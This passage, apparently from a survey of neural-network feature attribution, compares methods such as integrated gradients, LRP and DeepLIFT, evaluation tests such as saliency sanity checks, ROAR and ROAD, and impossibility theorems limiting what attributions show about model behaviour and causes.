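With other nonlinear functions, the methods can differ greatly. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), equals 0.5 at zero, so φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01, where the slope is 0.25. In the tests by Ancona and colleagues, the ε rule failed on sigmoid networks, concentrating the attributions on a few features. DeepLIFT was usually close to integrated gradients, but it loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that two components of transformers break conservation under the gradient × input rule, so LRP needs special rules for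 transformers too.

### One function, two explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP violate Implementation Invariance. Their example compares the function f from earlier in this section with

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input, because both give zero when x₁ is below 1 and their formulas agree above that. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2, while in g the ReLU around x₁ − 1 has a multiplier of 2/3. Unlike derivatives, finite differences generally combine to a different total when a function is split into different steps.

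LRP's result depends on the rule. The ε rule gives (3, −1) for both networks if biases receive a share of the relevance, because it then equals gradient × input. If biases receive none, it gives the same two results as DeepLIFT.

The z⁺ rule can even assign relevance to regions of an image that cannot affect the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a classifier with such regions. Adding a layer with two units that responded to those regions and cancelled each other did not change the classifier's function. But the z⁺ rule ignores the negative unit, so it sent almost all the relevance through the positive one to those regions.

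Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such differences are undesirable because training could produce either version of a function, depending on the random starting weights. Defenders reply that the network's structure is part of what they want to explain. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) states that these methods describe how messages pass through the network, so its structure affects the result by design. This is a reasonable aim for an engineer studying how a particular network computes its output, but it does not help a patient who asks which measurements a diagnosis depends on, since f and g respond identically to every change in their inputs.

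The same paper recommends rewriting each network in a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging a batch normalisation layer with the convolution next to it. This treats at least some structural differences as accidental. This rewriting would not reconcile the two explanations in the example, because neither f nor g has adjacent linear layers to merge.

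## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to check a method against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew what mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate it. When an attribution map looks odd, the method may be inaccurate, or the model may really rely on the features the map highlights.

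A map that looks right is weak evidence that it reflects the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several methods' maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Some of the maps closely resembled the edges, and the edges often fell on parts of the image that seemed relevant to the class.

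### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In their parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones and compared the maps for the same image before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and also one at a time with the others left intact.

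The label test compares the attribution maps of two networks, one trained on images with their true labels and the other on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network is trained until its answers match the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. It can only memorise these labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

The parameter test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 steps, as well as a small convolutional network and a fully connected one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The label test used only the smaller networks. Both tests compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixels, once with the signs and once with absolute values. The ImageNet comparisons added two measures of visual similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a measure that compares the directions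 of edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on these measures.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the parameter test because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or entirely random. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

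The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) were mixed. A bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

This happens because the pixel values are factors in the attribution. Suppose four pixels have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the derivatives 1, −1, 1 and −1, so that gradient × input is (8, −4, 2, −1). If random weights change the derivatives to −1, −1, 1 and 1, the attributions become (−8, −4, 2, 1). The absolute values are unchanged, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is −0.2. The effect is strongest for MNIST, because its background pixels are zero. Whether these two methods pass therefore depends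 on whether the map shows signs, and a map of absolute values may mostly reflect the input image.

Even a true gradient can trace an image's edges when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs receiving that pixel are on. In a uniform area, the same ones are on for every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, different ones are on, so the derivative changes, even if the filter is random.

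### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of comparing maps from trained and untrained networks depends on the data as well as the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but an untrained network's map may reasonably highlight it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

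They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always named the photograph from one group of five classes, here the espresso, which appeared on the left or right at random. For both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from an untrained network's maps.

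Yona and Greenfeld's comparison shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, so the original result was partly due to the choice of data. Nie and colleagues had a different objection: the picture hardly changes when the user selects a different class of the same network. The comparison does not answer this objection, because Yona and Greenfeld used different networks, whose filters can differ. They also judged the maps by eye.

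The result of the parameter test also depends on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored the changes in the maps for 15 images by eye. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and IG scored 5, while on EfficientDet-D0 both scored 7. Guided backpropagation scored higher on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method never alters the backward pass and gives the ordinary gradient.

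Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. Part of the problem is the similarity measure. One factor of the SSIM between two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor, which counts as the best possible result. A method that ignored the model and drew random numbers would therefore come first. Gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from its noisiness.

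Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network's layers from the top down leaves much of its behaviour intact. Until the last steps, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. If they do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. When two units feed into a random layer whose weights are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, a unit ten times as active as the other contributes more about 94 per cent of the time.

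Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry activations past the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. A map that stayed partly the same would then be more faithful than one that changed completely. This argument is weaker at the end of the cumulative test, when every layer is random.

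The tests are still informative as a yes-or-no check, which is how Binder and colleagues recommend using them. If a map stays the same after every weight is randomized, as with the bone X-rays, it cannot explain what the network learned about that image. If the map changes, the method depends on the weights in some way, but it may still describe the model badly.

### Deleting pixels

Deletion tests keep the model fixed and change the image. The researcher sets the pixels with the highest attributions to a neutral value, such as the average colour, and measures how far the model's confidence or accuracy falls. A faster fall gives the attribution a better score. Kim and colleagues combined a test of this type with its reverse to compare Spectral IG with other path methods.

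Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient × input and IG, although guided backpropagation had done worst in the randomisation tests. It may have done well here because blurring removes edges and texture, which make up most of what it reproduces. It could then score well by finding the detailed parts of a photograph, even if the model doesn't rely on them.

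A more general flaw of deletion tests is that the altered images are unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

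### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, it has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 50 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

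If accuracy falls sharply, the method has found pixels that carry information about the class. The test is expensive. Hooker and colleagues used 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for each altered dataset, or 2,700 in all. The table gives accuracy on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, where a network trained on unaltered images reached 84.54 per cent:

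| Pixels removed first | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.66 | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| Edges | 81.17 | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| Highest gradient | 83.79 | 83.09 | 78.36 |
| Highest IG | 84.01 | 83.78 | 80.87 |
| Highest SmoothGrad | 83.97 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.29 | 64.83 | 8.34 |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients or IG values did less damage than removing pixels at random, and removing those with the highest SmoothGrad values did even less. The results for ImageNet and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, were similar. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and a related method that uses their variance did clearly more damage than random removal.

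The result for gradients is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so a pixel with a large negative derivative was among the last removed. Saliency maps use absolute values, which give the same ranking as squares. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients and IG values before ranking, both did slightly better than random removal. This is still a poor result for methods meant to find the most important pixels.

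ROAR also tests a newly trained model rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark and ignores the horse. A correct map highlights the watermark. A new network trained on images without the watermark learns to recognise the horse, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is gone, and they remove pixels in several stages to detect this.

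### Class information in the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose images in one class have an object on the left and images in the other have one on the right. Removing the pixels that a correct map marks as important removes the object, but the retrained network can classify the image by the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map again gets a bad score.

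If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, the information that x′ contains about the class is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here I(x′; C) is the mutual information between x′ and C, and a vertical bar means "given". The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The last term would offset the second if the mask were hard to recognise in the altered image. But when a single colour replaces the removed pixels, a network can easily recognise the mask, so the last term is close to zero.

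The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from IG averaged over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

An alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), disguises the removed pixels. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. The altered images are close enough to ordinary ones that ROAD does not retrain the network, so it tests the original model. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

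If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, these two tests gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a rank correlation of about 0. The new filling raised this to about 0.6. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other.

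For IG, averaging over noisy copies now gave the best result, followed by IG itself and then the squared average, which Hooker and colleagues had found far better than the other two. The filling is not the only reason for this reversal, since IG had already beaten its squared average on CIFAR-10 in a test that used a fixed colour and retraining. Rong and colleagues did not test plain gradients, but Bhusal and colleagues later used ROAD to check that smoothing a network's feature maps did not make its gradient and IG maps less faithful.

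### The advantage of blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that both tests favour blurry maps. They first ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species, using two ways of removing pixels that don't involve a model. Accuracy was 71 per cent when half of the pixels were removed individually at random, but 28 per cent when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, while a large hole can hide the whole bird.

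Song and colleagues then blurred nine kinds of map, most of them from gradient-based methods, before removing pixels. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. But blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels with the highest IG values were gone. Smoother maps such as Grad-CAM's did much better, and blurring the paper's own maps made them do as well as Grad-CAM's.

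In an extreme example from Song and colleagues, each image has two pixels and the label equals the first. The attribution map highlights one pixel or the other, depending on the model. Replacing every map with one that highlights the first pixel makes the ROAR score perfect, but the maps no longer contain any information about the model.

The blurred maps were not necessarily worse. Blurring adds no information, but neither does averaging noisy measurements, and averaging can still make an estimate more accurate. A model may also depend on a region as a whole more than on any single pixel in it. The results do show that a better ROAR or ROAD score does not establish that a map reflects the model better. SmoothGrad-Squared's success may be partly due to the shape of the holes it left in the images, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects.

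### Planted answers

Researchers can also build data for which they know the right features in advance. Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. Each example was

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label is whether z is positive, a is zero for all but the first four features, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. A deletion test without retraining showed a quick fall in accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until the informative features began to go.

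Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the formula suggests another interpretation. The 12 features measure the shared noise, so a least-squares model gives them weights that subtract it from the other four. Similarly, if one microphone records speech and traffic and another records only traffic, subtracting the second recording from the first gives the best estimate of the speech. The deletion test therefore correctly showed that the trained model depended on the 12 features, even though a new model could do without them, as ROAR showed. The planted answer identifies only the features that predict the label, and the model may also use others.

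Yona and Greenfeld's image tasks provide a better planted answer, because a network must use the relevant object to be accurate. The plain-gradient maps they showed were correct. But Shah and colleagues used images with a digit in one block and a meaningless pattern in the other, and found that ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both. Designing the data this way ensures that an accurate network uses the right object, but the network may still be sensitive to other parts of the image.

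### Localisation in larger vision models

Localisation tests check whether a map highlights the region that a person has marked as relevant. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used these tests to study whether larger models have better maps. They tested 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million weights on photographs of pets and on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and collapsed lungs. Doctors had marked the diseased areas in the X-rays, and the pet photographs came with outlines of the animals.

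Their main measure takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the marked region contains and counts the fraction that lie inside it. A random map would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table compares this with the range of scores across the 11 models:

| Images | Random map | Plain gradient | IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.35 |
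| Pets | 0.30 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

Cedro and Chlebus note that the scores for collapsed lungs are close to zero partly because the marked regions are tiny. But the gradient and IG maps' scores are not far above chance on the other images either, even though most of the models classified those images almost perfectly.

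A second measure averages the share of positive attribution inside the region and the share of negative attribution outside it. Random maps score 0.5, and the plain gradient and IG scored between 0.495 and 0.504 in every case. This is unsurprising for plain gradients, because brightening a pixel on the animal can easily lower the output.

Larger models did not have consistently better maps. Cedro and Chlebus compared models of different sizes within the same family in 90 statistical tests, covering five explanation methods and both measures. They found no significant difference in 48 tests. The largest model was best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small. This is reasonable evidence against a general benefit from size within the range tested, but the tasks had only two classes each, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards.

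Cedro and Chlebus also randomised ten layers of some of the models and measured the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For the plain gradient of a ResNet-50, the change was 0.85 when the network was trained only on the pet photographs and 0.998 when it was first trained on ImageNet. Localisation improved much less, from 0.33 to 0.37. A map can therefore depend almost entirely on the learned weights and still highlight little of the animal.

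The collapsed-lung classifiers were reasonably accurate even though their maps mostly missed the regions doctors had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on something else in the X-rays, such as an imaging artefact. The maps could also be misrepresenting models that do use the right region, or the doctors' markings could leave out medically relevant context. A low localisation score is consistent with all three explanations. A more direct check would be to alter the marked region, while keeping the X-ray realistic, and see whether the prediction changes.

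## What can and cannot be inferred from an attribution

An attribution can be correct and still mislead, because readers often want to know something that the method does not measure. They tend to draw three conclusions:

- A positive score means that raising the feature would raise the output.
- A score of zero means that the feature does not matter.
- A high score means that the feature is a cause of the outcome in the world.

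A function of one variable is enough to test the first two. Let f(x) be 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that, so it rises from 0 to 2 and then falls with a slope of −1. The table shows integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0, along with the plain gradient:

| Input x | Output | IG | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At x = 2 the attribution is positive, but raising x to 2.1 lowers the output to 0.9. At x = 3 the attribution is zero, although any small change in x changes the output. Both values are correct. Because IG is complete, the attribution here equals the output at x minus the output at the baseline, and this difference doesn't depend on the slope at x.

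The gradient gives the right direction for small changes at all three inputs. But as the earlier examples showed, it can be badly wrong for large changes and zero for an important feature.

### A theorem about complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is not limited to a few odd functions. Their theorem has five premises:

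1. The method is complete, relative to a baseline that can be one input or a distribution of inputs.
2. The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. (For complete methods, the earlier Linearity and Dummy axioms imply this.)
3. The user asks about changes of at most δ in a feature, and at least part of the baseline lies further away than that.
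4. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does within δ of the input, the class includes models that do the same there and continue outside in straight lines. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
5. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone.

A decision rule has one worst-case probability of being right for the rising models and another for the falling ones. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

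The proof uses two models with the same attribution but opposite slopes at the input. Take the input 2, the baseline 0 and changes to the input of at most 0.1. Both models have the value 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline. The first has a slope of +1 between 1.9 and 2.1, so its value at x = 1.9 is 0.9, and a straight line connects that point to the baseline. The second has a slope of −1 over the same interval, so its line to the baseline starts from 1.1 at x = 1.9. Both models have an attribution of 1. A rule based on the attribution must therefore return "rising" with the same probability r for both, so it is right with probability r for the first and 1 − r for the second.

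Changing the value at the baseline can give either model any attribution. If that value is 6 instead of 0, the attribution becomes −5. For many features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, so the difficulty arises even when the features do not interact.

The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as IG and the Shapley value do. Later papers have misdescribed it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

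The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding which way to change a feature, such as an applicant's credit score, to get a better result. The other is checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer drug trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

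### Whether the theorem describes trained models

The theorem is limited to the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class, but training may rarely produce the models for which a rule fails. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not exclude this possibility, but they offer evidence that complete methods also fail in less extreme cases.

Part of that evidence is a calculation for simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. With n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 per cent of the time. For example, when a = 1, the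 attribution is −0.64 but the slope is 1. The percentage depends on the distribution chosen for a, so it is not an estimate of the error rate for real models.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data, on topics such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict if the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and if the feature's effect on the output was larger than that of 80 per cent of features.

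Integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. SHAP is a widely used method that estimates Shapley values by replacing absent features with values from other examples. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better, as did LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

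These results answer much of the objection for IG and SHAP, at least for small networks and changes to single features. The image results are weaker evidence about larger regions of a picture, because each feature was a single pixel. Single pixels have so little effect that much smaller changes to them did not alter the outputs at the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

These tests are relevant to how people use IG, because recourse depends on what happens when a feature changes from its present value. They are less fair as a criticism of the method itself, which is meant to compare an input with a baseline.

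### When the gradient is enough

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether a feature affects the output, but complete and linear methods may still fail to do so.

How small the change must be depends on the model. Their proposition refers to a single size of change for a whole class of models, but the proof finds a suitable size only for each model separately. No single size works for a rich class because, however small the range, some model in the class is flat at the input and has a bump elsewhere in the range. That model has zero gradient at the input, just like a model whose output never changes.

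Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this difficulty into a general result. They describe what the user already knows as a class of possible models. The prediction at one input rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a set of predictions that was possible before the explanation was given.

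By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. It remains uninformative if the user also knows that the gradient never exceeds a certain length, or that the model stays within a tiny distance of some linear function. This is because one can change a function's slope at the input by altering the function only in a tiny region around that input, without changing its values at any of the sampled inputs. Gradients at any finite number of inputs do not help, because the same alteration works at each of them.

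The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, the first-order approximation for a step of length d is off by at most ½βd². The output is therefore certain to move in the predicted direction for any step shorter than 2|s|/β, where s is the derivative along the step.

For the rippled function x + 0.01·sin(1000x), β is 10,000 and the slope at zero is 11, so the prediction is safe for steps up to 0.0022. The function falls below its starting value after a step of about 0.0035. For a smoother function with β = 4 and a slope of −1, the safe distance is 0.5. A gradient is therefore much more useful when β is known, but for a deep network β may be unknown or too large to help.

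Günther and colleagues regard explanations as reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, but as a problem in legal or medical settings. Their theory covers tables of data, not text or images. Their standard for an informative explanation is strict because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty, but it is also lenient because restricting the model in a tiny region is enough to meet it.

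### Querying the model directly

To find out what a model does when a feature changes, one can change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for testing whether a feature has any effect within a range of length δ. They assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and try n random values from the range.

Suppose the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range. It must then also differ from its original value at every point within ε/L of that place, so the effect is visible over a stretch of length 2ε/L. Each random value misses this stretch with probability 1 − 2ε/(Lδ), and the chance of finding the effect is

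1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never detects an effect if the feature has none. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, ten random values find an existing effect 99 per cent of the time. The formula overestimates this chance if the largest change occurs at the end of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside the range. The chance in this example then drops to 89 per cent. Evenly spaced values are more efficient, and three are certain to find the effect here.

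The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, the formula requires about 22,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance of success, or about 22 million if the largest change is in a corner of the range. Direct querying is practical for one or two features, or for a specific change such as removing the whole watermark, but not for an exhaustive search over many features. The method also requires knowing L, but knowing L would not help IG or SHAP, because the theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

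### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said they almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one said they often saw the methods disagree. Most meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Only one thought the scores themselves were comparable across methods.

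Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and IG. For a network trained to predict criminal defendants' risk scores from seven facts about them, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the correlation between IG and SmoothGrad over all pixels was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image instead of pixels, had a correlation of 0.90.

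Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with IG, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. In the one-variable example, the gradient at x = 2 is −1 and IG is 1, and both are correct.

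The way people choose between methods is harder to defend. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was shown and gradient × input 7 per cent. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, and whether the explanation matched the participant's intuition. The paper's summary reports that 86 per cent of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements at work, but this figure covers only the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

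Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. But agreement doesn't show that an inference is valid. For a function of one variable, every complete method gives the same attribution, so IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give +1 at x = 2. Someone who concluded from this that raising x raises the output would be wrong.

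### Correlated features

The same attribution method can give conflicting results if engineers retrain the model. When two features are always equal in the data, models with different gradients can make identical predictions. For example, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ would give the same outputs on that data, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Random differences in training may determine which model the engineers get.

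Caraker and colleagues build an impossibility theorem on this situation. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, not attributions for a single prediction, and they want a ranking to be:

- faithful, so that it matches the order of importance in the model it describes
- stable, so that it stays the same when the model is retrained
- complete, so that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties (this is not the completeness property of IG)

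The theorem assumes that, for some pair of correlated features x₁ and x₂, training can produce nearly equally good models that rank the pair in opposite orders. A faithful and complete ranking must then put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it cannot be stable. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption, which is plausible when two features are interchangeable but does not follow from correlation alone. If one of two correlated features is clearly the better predictor, every retrained model may rank it first. The evidence that the problem is common comes from Caraker and colleagues, who surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and each feature can rank first in about half of the retrained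 models. A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan could then depend on the random seed used in training.

To detect the problem, they recommend training at least five models and checking whether the difference in importance between two features is large compared with how much that difference varies across the models. To fix it, they recommend averaging the importance scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. In the example above, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1).

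The average better summarizes what the data can support, but it can misdescribe the model that made a decision. If the lender uses 2x₁, changing x₂ alone will not affect the outcome for any applicant, even if it would have under another model. A single model's ranking remains correct for that model, but it is not a finding about which feature matters more in the data or in the world.

### Causes in the world

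A feature with a high attribution score may not cause the outcome, even if the attribution describes the model perfectly. For example, a model that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained fingers may have a large positive gradient for the stains. Cleaning the fingers would lower the predicted risk, as the gradient indicates, but not the patient's actual risk. The stains help predict cancer because smoking causes both.

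A partial derivative holds the other features fixed, but a real intervention often changes several at once. At (1, 1), the two-input network from the earlier sections has a gradient of (6, −4). If every unit increase in x₁ causes x₂ to increase by two units, the output changes at a rate of 6 − 4 × 2 = −2 per unit of x₁. Raising x₁ in the world would therefore lower the output, even though the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is positive. A reader cannot infer this from the attribution alone, because the link between x₁ and x₂ is not part of the model.

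Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis because most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, while a causal reading requires assumptions about how the data were generated. Studies rarely state these assumptions, and they hold even less often. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a patient's SHAP values to judge what would happen if a highlighted risk factor were treated. The doctor would need to know how the treatment affects the patient's other features and whether the model's prediction would still be accurate afterwards.

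### Reporting the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey argue that there is "no assumption-free" attribution method, and that researchers should report an attribution's assumptions along with its values. They identify five choices that can determine the result, although not every method involves all of them:

| Choice | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent |
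| Reference | what the output is compared with |
| Path | which inputs lie between the reference and the actual input |
| Perturbation distribution | which changes count as local |
| Conservation rule | what quantity the method passes back through the network |

Their survey turns these choices into a ten-item checklist for published studies. Reporting the choices matters because changing the baseline alone can reverse the sign of every attribution, as it did for the two-input network.

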